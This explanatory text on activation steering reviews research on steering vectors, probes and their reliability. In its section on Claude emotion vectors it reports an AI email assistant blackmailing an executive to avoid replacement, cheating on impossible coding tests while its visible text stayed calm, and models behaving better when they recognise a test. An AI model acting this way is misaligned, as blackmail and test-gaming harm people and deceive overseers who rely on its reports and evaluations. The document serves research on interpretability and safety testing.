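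Bigelow and colleagues tested the prediction with questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The statements came from five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. For half of the statements the answer that fitted the persona was "Yes", and for the other half "No", so a vector that merely promoted the word "Yes" would have gained nothing. The team varied the strength of a difference-of-means vector. They also varied the number of example answers in the prompt, from none to 128, because examples can push a model into a persona too. They then fitted a formula with four adjustable numbers, a, b, c and k:

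log-odds = b + a × (strength) + c × (number of examples)ᵏ

For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions at steering strengths not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Results were similar for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B.

In this formula, steering can replace examples. If the log-odds start at −2.94 and examples add the square root of their number, the persona becomes the more likely answer after 9 examples. With a vector that adds 1 to the log-odds, 4 examples are enough, and with one that adds 2, a single example is enough. The measured points at which the persona became more likely followed the formula closely, with a correlation of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence for a persona and the vector as a change to the model's prior belief in it, though the formula would fit equally well without this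 interpretation.

The team fitted the formula to averages over 100 random prompts, so it may be much less accurate for a single conversation. It also holds only for moderate strengths. A strength of 1 adds the whole difference of means, and in Llama-3.1-8B the range was about −3 to 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and half that for the two kinds of moral nihilism. Beyond this range the probability drifted back towards 50 per cent, even with many examples in the prompt, because the vector was making the model's answers random instead of making it adopt the persona. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

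### Addition changes the length as well as the angle

Adding 4v to the earlier activation h = (3, 1), where v = (0.6, 0.8) is the politeness direction, gives (5.4, 4.2). The projection on v rises from 2.6 to 6.6 and the component perpendicular to v stays at 1.8, but the norm more than doubles, from 3.16 to 6.84.

The next block normally rescales its input to a standard size, so the strength of each part there depends on its share of the norm. Adding the vector left the remainder, which is everything in the activation other than politeness, at 1.8, but raised the norm from 3.16 to 6.84. The remainder's share therefore fell from 0.57 to 0.26, and it reaches the next block at less than half its former strength.

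The alternative is to rotate h towards v and keep its norm. If u is the unit vector along the remainder and t is the cosine you want with v, the rotated activation is

h′ = ‖h‖ × (t v + √(1 − t²) u)

Adding 4v raised the cosine to 6.6/6.84, or 0.965. Rotating to the same cosine gives a projection of 3.05 and a remainder of 0.83:

| | Projection on v | Remainder | Norm | Remainder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
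| Original h | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.16 | 0.57 |
| After adding 4v | 6.6 | 1.8 | 6.84 | 0.26 |
| After rotating to the same angle | 3.05 | 0.83 | 3.16 | 0.26 |

One argument for rotation is that its strength is easier to interpret. When you add a vector, the angle you get depends on the activation you started with. Adding the first v turns h by about 8 degrees, but going from 4v to 5v turns it by only 2. An activation ten times as long would hardly turn at all. Rotation can bring every token to the same angle, and an angle means the same thing in any model. Aparin and Gaintseva had to search a much wider range of α for Gemma than for the other models, but not when they measured the steering in degrees.

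Rotation is also the more general operation. *Angular Steering* (2025) shows that, if the norm stays fixed, adding a vector is the same as rotating by an angle of less than 180 degrees. Removing the component along v amounts to rotating the activation until it is perpendicular to v.

### What the norm contributes

People who favour rotation usually also claim that the angle of an activation holds the information about a concept, and that keeping the norm fixed protects the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva tested these two claims separately on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment.

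To test the first claim, they trained one linear probe on ordinary activations, another on activations rescaled to length 1, and a third on the norm alone. On film-review sentences in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 per cent. The pattern was similar in all 28 combinations of model and dataset, and the norm alone never scored above 58 per cent. So for these concepts, the angle holds nearly all the information a linear probe can use.

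For the second claim, they rotated activations to a chosen cosine with a difference-of-means vector, then multiplied the norm by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured the change in the target behaviour and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is a measure of how badly it predicts that text. If perplexity doubles, the model gives the correct next token half as much probability on average. The figures below are averages over models and datasets, and the perplexities are multiples of the unsteered model's.

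| Target cosine | Behaviour gain, norm kept (percentage points) | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Aparin and Gaintseva emphasise the last row, where making the vector 20 per cent longer cuts perplexity from 152 times its normal level to 84 times and barely changes the behaviour. They conclude that angle controls the concept and norm controls stability. The result counts against the idea that keeping the norm fixed is always safest, but the model is useless in practice at either perplexity. Most of the gain in behaviour is already present at a cosine of 0.3, where the extra length makes almost no difference. For steering at sensible strengths, the table is mainly evidence against turning the activation too far.

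The team argues that extra length helps because a longer vector leaves more room for information other than the concept. This is hard to reconcile with the rescaling before each block, since in most transformers a block receives the same input whether or not the vector is 20 per cent longer. The extra length does make the later layers' additions smaller relative to the vector they add to. If those layers respond badly to an unfamiliar activation, reducing their influence might explain the benefit.

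In a comparison of addition and rotation, researchers chose α separately for each token so that both methods reached the same angle. Addition did much less damage than rotation at high strengths. When they instead added one fixed vector everywhere, shrinking the result back to its original norm made little difference. A method that kept the norm and rotated every token by the same angle did badly at high strengths.

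One possible reason is that rotation turns the activation of the prompt's first token as much as any other token's, and the model may depend on that activation staying the same. In Llama and Qwen models, this activation can have a far larger norm than those of other tokens, so adding a fixed vector hardly changes its direction.

The remainder also matters. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned it by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) while keeping the norm and the cosine with the concept fixed, perplexity rose by a further 22 or 23 per cent on average. This fits the idea that the remainder holds everything else the model needs to write sensible text.

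These results all use one layer per model, difference-of-means vectors and a single random seed. They don't provide a rule for choosing the norm in a new model. For now, the argument for rotation is that it gives a clearer unit of strength. The evidence that it also protects fluency is weak.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

You can also get polite replies by asking the model for them. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering with this kind of prompting and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

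They took descriptions of 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts containing each concept, such as replies that bring in the Golden Gate Bridge. The steered model then answered ordinary instructions, and a language model acting as judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

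score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one that is fluent and about the bridge but doesn't address the question gets zero. This is a sensible way to score steering, since almost any vector can force a concept into the text if the rest of the reply is allowed to get worse.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, with most steering methods well behind. The best steering method was ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. Wu and colleagues call it competitive with prompting and fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means, despite the attention they had attracted.

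The difference of means was also among the best methods at detecting concepts. In the earlier example, a probe that corrected for correlated noise was clearly better, but it was given the exact covariance. With 72 texts on each side and thousands of dimensions, a probe is unlikely to estimate the covariance well, so the cruder difference of means may be safer.

Later work has found smaller gaps between the methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled sparse autoencoder directions with a supervised procedure and came close to the score of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. This suggests that many of the directions were usable and that the original labels were a large part of the problem. But the supervised procedure loses some of the method's original appeal, which was that it needed no labelled examples. *On Potentiality and Actuality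 Of Foundation Models* found a similarly small gap for its shift adapter, which scored 0.867 against LoRA's 0.914. Both scores are less than half the maximum of 2.

RePS beat the earlier gradient-trained vectors on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. It was also harder to defeat when used to suppress a concept. Users can often get around an instruction such as "never mention the bridge" with a cleverly worded message, but the same attacks did not work against the vector. This makes sense because the developer applies the vector outside the conversation, where users can't override it by writing a message.

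Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what prompting does that steering doesn't. They took replies that a model had written under an instruction, such as to flatter the user, and ran each reply through the model with and without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations shows what the instruction changes at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, it changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Adding the same vector at every token doesn't reproduce this pattern, and neither does bringing every token to the same projection. So the uniform effect across tokens that makes rotation attractive may be the wrong goal.

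Their own method lets the activation determine the strength:

h′ = h + α × ReLU(w · h + b) × z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b form a small probe. When w · h + b is negative, the ReLU returns zero and the token's h is unchanged. Heyman and Vandeputte train z, w and b on replies in which the instruction worked, to reproduce the changes the instruction made. They report that the method beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially among coherent replies, and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and a persona-steering test.

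The vector was also trained only to make the desired replies more probable, without matching the activations. This worked better for some instructions. Imitating the model's own mechanism is a useful source of ideas, but it isn't always the best way to control the output.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking its concepts from sparse autoencoder labels, which are often very narrow, and for testing on a random sample of instructions instead of ones designed for each concept. AxBench's fluency scale also has only three steps, so a steered model could become noticeably duller or less accurate without losing a point. Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which stronger steering, by various methods, weakened the model's other abilities. Prompting remains the sensible first choice for most practical purposes. Steering makes more sense where prompting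 doesn't work, or for testing what an internal representation does.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has used steering for this kind of test on one of its commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotion words. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, on 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged the results over all the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.

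To remove differences unrelated to emotion, the researchers also recorded activations on neutral text, found the directions in which these varied most, and removed those directions from each vector. The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When the researchers varied only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the readings changed with how dangerous the dose was.

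In the first steering experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then added emotion vectors at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, steering changed preferences more when the emotion's reading had tracked the original preferences more closely, with a correlation of 0.85. This is better evidence than a probe alone could provide, because the readings predicted the effects of an intervention.

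The best-known experiment used a fictional company. The model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and also that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs of one version of the scenario. Here are the results when the researchers added or subtracted a vector with a length of 5 per cent of the average norm:

| Vector | Subtracted | Added |
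|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 0% | 72% |
| "Calm" | 66% | 0% |

These effects are striking for such a small push. At a single layer, a vector of that length can turn an activation of average norm by at most about 3 degrees. But the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it acts, and small changes at each token may build up because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

The figures for "desperate" roughly fit the log-odds account. The rise from 22 to 72 per cent is an increase of 2.2 in log-odds, and an equal decrease from 22 per cent would give 3 per cent. At a true rate of 3 per cent, about a fifth of samples of fifty runs would contain no cases, so the observed zero is not very surprising.

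Other vectors clearly don't fit the log-odds account. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 2.5 per cent of the norm and then reduced it. At higher strengths the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, which is little better but doesn't count as blackmail. Subtracting "calm" at 10 per cent of the norm often had the same result. The log-odds account covers a choice between two outputs, and here a third became likely. A falling rate of one bad behaviour can therefore be misleading unless someone reads the transcripts.

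The emotion vectors also can't be sorted simply into those that improve behaviour and those that worsen it. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model's reasoning then contained fewer moral doubts. Adding "loving" made the model more likely to endorse a user's delusions, such as the belief that his paintings predict disasters, while subtracting it made replies harsher. Adjusting the "loving" vector therefore can't remove both faults.

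In another experiment, the team gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector most strongly, and about 70 per cent when they added it most strongly. In one of the steered transcripts, the model's writing stayed calm and methodical as it cheated, so someone monitoring only the text would have missed the change that led to the cheating.

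Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything. The vectors represent emotion concepts, and they activate for characters in stories and users as well as for the assistant. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

### Steering in tests before release

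That last problem affects safety testing generally. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Telling the model that it isn't in a test is unlikely to help, since a test might well include such a message. With steering, researchers can instead make a vector by contrasting activations on text that looks like a test with activations on text that looks like real use, subtract it from the model's activations, and run the test again.

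Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on capabilities and safety tests, with each major model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses that card's steering experiments, which followed the discovery that the model had become increasingly aware of evaluations.

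Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model at the time, and on Claude Opus 4.7. In Mythos Preview, suppressing the representation of being tested made its behaviour slightly worse. In Opus 4.7, steering with the same three contrasts increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Ordinary test results may therefore have made both models look somewhat safer than they were.

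The size of the error is harder to establish. A vector made by contrasting tests with real conversations contains every consistent difference between them. For example, these tests often involve an obvious moral dilemma, which is rare in ordinary conversations. If the vector also encodes the presence of a dilemma, subtracting it could make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to whether it recognises the test. Steering with random vectors of the same length can show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, but it can't separate two differences that always occur together in the examples.

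In Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the "happy" vector reduced blackmail. In Mythos Preview, however, vectors for positive emotions increased the rate of destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced it, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card. The two experiments tested different models and behaviours, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer who had relied on the Sonnet 4.5 result and added "happy" as a general safety measure could have made Mythos Preview more destructive.

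## Why a direction steers some behaviours and not others

The "happy" vector improved behaviour in one model and worsened it in another. Even within a single model, a vector that promotes a behaviour on average may have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others.

Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, documented this for difference-of-means vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. They used multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the 10 dollars is the answer that matches the behaviour, a preference for immediate rewards. The propensity for the behaviour on one question is

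m = score(matching answer) − score(other answer)

where the scores are the ones the model gives to the two answer tokens, so m is the log-odds of one answer over the other. The effect of steering on that question is the change in m.

Suppose a vector raises m by 2 on 70 questions out of 100 and lowers it by 1 on the other 30. The average effect is +1.1, even though the vector moves m the wrong way on 30 questions. Tan and colleagues found that a significant share of inputs were "anti-steerable" in this way, partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples were balanced.

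Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, so the difficulty seemed to come more from the behaviour or its examples than from the model. The vectors also had less effect when the prompt contained instructions that were missing from the training examples. They generalised best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, which is when steering is least needed.

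### Agreement and separation

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looks for the cause in the activations used to build the vector. Parts of the work appeared earlier in a paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of the multiple-choice data sets. For each behaviour, he built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 other questions.

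He ran every training question through the model twice, once with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and once with the other letter, and each time recorded the activation at that letter after layer 13 of 32. The difference between the two activations estimates the behaviour's direction from that one question. The steering vector s is the average of these differences.

Directional agreement measures how well the average represents the individual questions. It is the mean cosine between each question's difference and s. Here are two invented behaviours with four questions each:

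| | Behaviour A | Cosine with s | Behaviour B | Cosine with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | (5, 2) | 0.93 |
| Question 2 | (2, −1) | 0.89 | (5, −2) | 0.93 |
| Question 3 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | (−1, 2) | −0.45 |
| Question 4 | (2, −1) | 0.89 | (−1, −2) | −0.45 |
| Average | (2, 0) | 0.89 | (2, 0) | 0.24 |

The two steering vectors are identical, so they don't show which behaviour will be easier to steer. But if each difference shows how the model represents the behaviour in that context, adding (2, 0) pushes questions 3 and 4 of behaviour B the wrong way.

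Separation measures how much the two groups of activations overlap along s. Braun projected every activation onto s and computed the discriminability index

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋) / 2)

where the plus and minus signs stand for the matching and non-matching answers. If the two means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, then d′ is 2. If the standard deviation is 4, d′ is only 0.5.

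Adding all of s moves every activation by 2. Assume that both groups are normally distributed and that the model switches answers at the midpoint between their means. In the first case, the share of non-matching activations beyond the midpoint rises from 16 to 84 per cent. In the second, it rises only from 40 to 60 per cent, so four inputs in five stay on the same side. In this simple model, poor separation explains why steering fails to change the answer on many inputs, and poor agreement explains why it has the opposite of the intended effect on some.

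In the thesis, steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement and for behaviours whose two groups were better separated along s. Anyone can compute both measures from the training activations before steering.

Two groups can overlap along the steering vector and still be easy to separate in another direction, so a low d′ along the steering vector doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept. In the earlier politeness example with correlated noise, d′ is 1 along the difference of means but 1.67 along the best probe's direction.

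Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and their success varied across behaviours in similar ways. So rewording the prompts is unlikely to make a difficult behaviour easier to steer. He concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. That may well be right, but low agreement could also occur because a data set groups several different behaviours under one name. Its differences would then disagree even if the model had a clean direction for each behaviour.

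### A signal-to-noise ratio, tested on six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice data sets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as the slope of the average m against steering strength, and compared it with several properties of the training activations. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

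SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance of group + plus total variance of group −)

Total variance sums the variance over all dimensions, whereas d′ uses only the variance along s. Two other measures came from the study of shapes in activation space. Manifold capacity reflects how easily the two clouds of activations can be separated after projection into fewer dimensions, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the cloud of differences occupies.

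These are the correlations with steerability. The last two columns combine all six models and adjust for the data set or for the layer:

| Measure | Range across models | Adjusted for data set | Adjusted for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

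Adjusting for the data set means comparing layers for the same behaviour, so the SNR may also help researchers choose a layer. Over all models and data sets, its correlation with steerability was 0.76. This corresponds to 58 per cent of the variance, which is a lot for one number computed in advance. But steerability is a slope averaged over questions, so even a perfect prediction of it wouldn't show on how many questions steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

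To find out why the SNR works, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction v₀:

x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

The two groups differ in α. The other terms imitate superposition, with a random few of the unrelated features active in each example. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between s and v₀, but only −0.33 with the number of active features and close to zero with the largest overlap between features. The paper takes this as evidence that a high SNR predicts good steering because it indicates that s is closely aligned with the true direction.

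The experiment supports this less strongly than the 0.91 suggests, because simple statistics predict a close link. If the unrelated features follow the same distribution in both groups, s misses v₀ only through sampling error. Let δ be the true distance between the group means, T the combined total variance and n the number of examples in each group. The sampling error in s has a squared length of about T/n, so

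cosine² ≈ δ² / (δ² + T/n)

With 100 examples per group, the cosine is 0.30 when δ²/T is 0.001, 0.71 when it is 0.01, and 0.95 when it is 0.1. Collecting more examples would raise all three cosines.

More examples don't help if the polite training texts also differ from the rude ones in another way, such as length. The two groups might then be well separated, but partly by length. A high SNR therefore doesn't confirm that the vector represents politeness, though a low SNR is a good reason to doubt that it does. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their results are correlations. They also measured only answer scores, so better-separated behaviours could be easier to steer even if steering them reduces fluency more.

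### A cylinder around each input

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, cite work by Bas and Novak in which separation also did not consistently track the results of steering. They argue that some of the unpredictability would remain even with better vectors. Their hypothesis keeps the idea that concepts are fixed directions but assumes that these directions overlap, as superposition implies.

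Take an input whose activation is r, and let r′ be the activation for a fluent, polite reply to it. The ideal push for this input is r′ − r, which Gao and colleagues call the central axis. It contains more than politeness, because a fluent polite reply will differ from the original in other ways too. Suppose the axis is

(4, 0) = (3, 2) + (1, −2)

where (3, 2) is the contribution of politeness and (1, −2) is the contribution of everything else. The sideways parts, 2 and −2, cancel. This cancellation is no discovery about language models, since the axis is by definition the sum of the contributions.

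A vector averaged over many examples will rarely match the axis of any particular input. Compare (4, 1) with (4, −1). Both are 14 degrees away from the axis, so by angle they are equally good. But in terms of the two contributions they are quite different:

(4, 1) = 1.125 × (3, 2) + 0.625 × (1, −2)

(4, −1) = 0.875 × (3, 2) + 1.375 × (1, −2)

Compared with the ideal push, the first vector adds more politeness and less of every other concept. The second adds less politeness and more of the other concepts, which may obscure the effect of the politeness.

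In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector can lean away from the axis in any sideways direction. Gao and colleagues summarise these possibilities with a plane at right angles to the axis. One direction in the plane is the sideways part of the target concept, and the other is the main sideways variation of the remaining concepts. The axis and the angle around it define the cylinder that the hypothesis is named after. They hypothesise that some ranges of angle, called sensitive sectors, help the concept appear, while others delay or suppress it. Each input has its own cylinder, so the same steering vector can fall in a helpful sector for one input and an unhelpful one for another.

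Under the hypothesis, if you know the axis, you can roughly estimate how strong a steering vector's sideways effects will be on a single input from how far the vector leans away from the axis. But you can't tell from the axis which way of leaning is helpful. The same (4, 0) could be the sum of (3, −2) for politeness and (1, 2) for the rest, and then (4, −1) would be the better vector. So a researcher can predict the general trend from difference vectors, but not whether steering will work on a particular input.

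Gao and colleagues report that the expected structure appeared consistently across 100 concepts, several models and different steering methods. Their impossibility argument covers only what can be inferred from difference vectors. It doesn't rule out other tests, such as adding a little of the vector to an input and checking whether the log-odds of the behaviour go up. For a new input, nobody knows the axis until they have the activation for a good polite reply, so the hypothesis is more useful for explaining why results vary than for predicting them.

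### One vector for four tasks

The cylinder still depends on the assumption that concepts are directions and that their contributions add. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) uses two experiments to argue against building on that assumption. In the first, he used gradient descent to train a single vector v and four strengths. At each strength, adding v steered the model towards one of four tasks and not the other three. One task was to write with a negative tone, for instance about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

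In the second experiment, two trained vectors each steered the model well for their own task. Adding both at once made the model do a third task unrelated to either.

The experiments contradict the two properties that Anthropic had set out for linear representations. The first, intensity as scaling, means that a longer vector should produce more of the same concept, but Hewitt's vector produced a different task at each length. The second, composition as addition, means that the sum of two vectors should produce both concepts.

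A network doesn't need much machinery to respond like this. Three ReLUs are enough for a response that appears only at medium strengths:

ReLU(α − 1) − 2 × ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

This is zero up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is zero again from α = 3. With several such bumps at different values of α, one direction could trigger several tasks. Surprisingly, gradient descent can find directions like this in ordinary language models, for ordinary steering goals.

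There is also a way to get similar results from entirely linear scores, if the tasks compete for the output. Suppose that a vector adds α to the score of task A and 3α − 4 to the score of task B. A leads at strength 1 and B leads at strength 3, although both scores are straight lines. Competition can imitate the second experiment too:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the first vector | 10 | 0 | 6 |
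| Adding the second vector | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Adding both | 10 | 10 | 12 |

If competition were the whole explanation, Hewitt's vectors would be mixtures of several concept directions, and a defender of the hypothesis could keep both properties. But tasks compete only when they exclude each other. A reply can have a negative tone and still do most other things, so competition probably doesn't explain everything. Either way, a developer who has tested a vector at one strength can't assume that doubling the strength will produce a larger version of the same effect.

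Defenders can also object that the vectors were found by gradient descent, so the model may never use them on its own. If it doesn't, they may show little about how it represents a negative tone in ordinary text.

Hewitt anticipates this and sees no reason to call the alternatives more natural. He argues that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples.

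The point about better steering doesn't answer the objection, but the request for a definition is fair. A vector could be called natural if, on ordinary text, the projection of the activations onto it rises and falls with the concept. The projection onto a vector for four tasks would then need four distinct levels, one for each kind of text, which seems unlikely but is easy to check. Under a definition like this, the hypothesis might still hold as a description of ordinary processing. The definition would be less useful to people who steer, because many choose gradient-trained vectors for their performance.

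Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, so he doesn't reject the weak form of the hypothesis. He objects to assuming linearity without checking it, particularly in safety work.

### What a model reports and what it does

A steering vector can also fail by changing how a model describes itself but not how it behaves. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this in four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player turns over cards for points until stopping or hitting a losing card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. For self-report, they used a general personality questionnaire and one that asks directly about risky activities.

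They made steering vectors by nine methods, which fall into four families:

- instructions for one of the games, such as to flip as many cards as possible
- the model's own choices, by comparing situations in which it took more and less risk
- descriptions of a risk-taking person that never mention the games
- broad personality profiles that never mention risk

They added each vector at a standard strength, subtracted it at the same strength, and recorded the difference in the model's answer probabilities. They did the same with eight random vectors per model, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect. The table shows each family's median effect, measured in those standard deviations, and how many combinations of method, model and test passed the threshold.

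| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Passed | Effect on self-report | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 11 of 16 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) | 24 of 32 |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.8 | Few |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | None | 6.6 | Most |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | None | 8.9 | Most |

The last two families together passed in 31 of 40 combinations for self-report but in none of the 40 for behaviour. Steering at up to eight times the standard strength did not change this. So steering can make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without changing how it plays the card game.

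Only the task instructions seemed to affect both, and that effect came mostly from their wording. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible contains the idea of a large number as well as risk. On their project page, Kocielnik and colleagues report building twelve vectors for such surface features and subtracting their directions from the steering vectors. The task-instruction vectors kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74 per cent for the own-choice vectors.

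The own-choice vectors kept only 7 per cent of their effect on the other game, so they may represent something as narrow as "this is a good moment to turn over another card". The study found no single vector that controls willingness to take risks across both games and both questionnaires. It measured single answers from fairly small models, so a large model working through a long task might behave differently.

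By contrast, the readings of Anthropic's emotion vectors predicted how strongly each vector would change the model's preferences. Researchers have to test separately for each trait whether a vector's readings predict its effect on behaviour.

### Combining several vectors

The vectors that changed self-report were nearly perpendicular to those that changed behaviour, so Kocielnik and colleagues tried adding one of each. Reported and actual risk-taking moved in the same direction in 91 per cent of combinations. When the team reversed the sign of the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77 per cent of combinations (69 to 89 per cent depending on the model), so a model could report being more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

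Adding the two vectors worked reasonably well here, unlike in Hewitt's second experiment. They were nearly perpendicular and affected outputs that the team measured in separate conversations, so they interfered little with each other. When a behaviour vector also had some effect on self-report, it was harder to move behaviour and self-report in opposite directions. Each extra standard deviation of that effect lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

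Adding more vectors also makes the total change larger. Four perpendicular vectors, each 5 per cent as long as the activation's norm, add up to a vector 10 per cent as long. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the sum is about 16 per cent as long. Vectors that are harmless separately may therefore push the activation far enough to damage the text when combined. Hewitt mentions Hong and colleagues and van der Weij and colleagues, who found it hard to steer robustly for several concepts at once, though both groups also offer ways to improve it.

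### Truth probes and answers in character

A probe may follow a trait closely even when the model's answer hardly depends on the direction the probe reads. In the forum post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) experimented with probes for whether a model treats a statement as true. Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models said that 41 to 89 per cent of a set of false beliefs from that time were true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without it. The probes' readings also moved towards "true".

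The truth directions Ghosh tested explain little of the persona's effect on the models' answers. If the persona changed the answers by changing the truth representation, removing the truth directions from the activations should have made the models go back to calling the beliefs false. Instead, the persona's effect shrank by only 0 to 13 per cent. Ghosh tried again with a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect.

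Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect in these four model families but less certain of the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes. The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the one for changing it, so removing a probe's direction may leave most of a model's representation of truth intact. The experiment shows that the models' answers depend little on the directions the probes found, but other information about truth could still affect those answers.

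Even so, a simple lie detector based on this probe would miss false statements that a model makes in character, because the probe labels them "true". The probe's high correlation with the answers also does not show that changing the probed direction would change what the model asserts.

### Checks before relying on a vector

Directional agreement and separation take little compute, so measuring them at several layers is a sensible first check. If both are low at every layer, a reasonable next step is to read the training examples to see whether they show one behaviour. If they seem to, a single fixed vector may be the wrong tool.

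The next step is to steer on new inputs and check the effect on each one. The inputs should resemble those in actual use, including any system instructions. Multiple-choice tests should swap the order of the answers so that a preference for "A" isn't mistaken for the behaviour. The test also needs enough inputs, because even if steering shifts the behaviour the wrong way on none of 100 inputs, the true share of such inputs could still be about 3 per cent.

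Random vectors of the same length are still a useful control, but they can't show whether a steering vector works through some side feature of its training examples. To test this, researchers can build separate vectors for the likely side features, such as large numbers or text length, and subtract those directions to see how much of the effect remains, as Kocielnik and colleagues did.

Tests of steering have to measure the behaviour itself. Someone who wants a cautious agent should test how it handles risky choices in more than one kind of task, rather than rely on a questionnaire or a probe. Because of Hewitt's experiments, they should also run these tests at the exact strength they intend to use, with every other vector that will be active at the same time.

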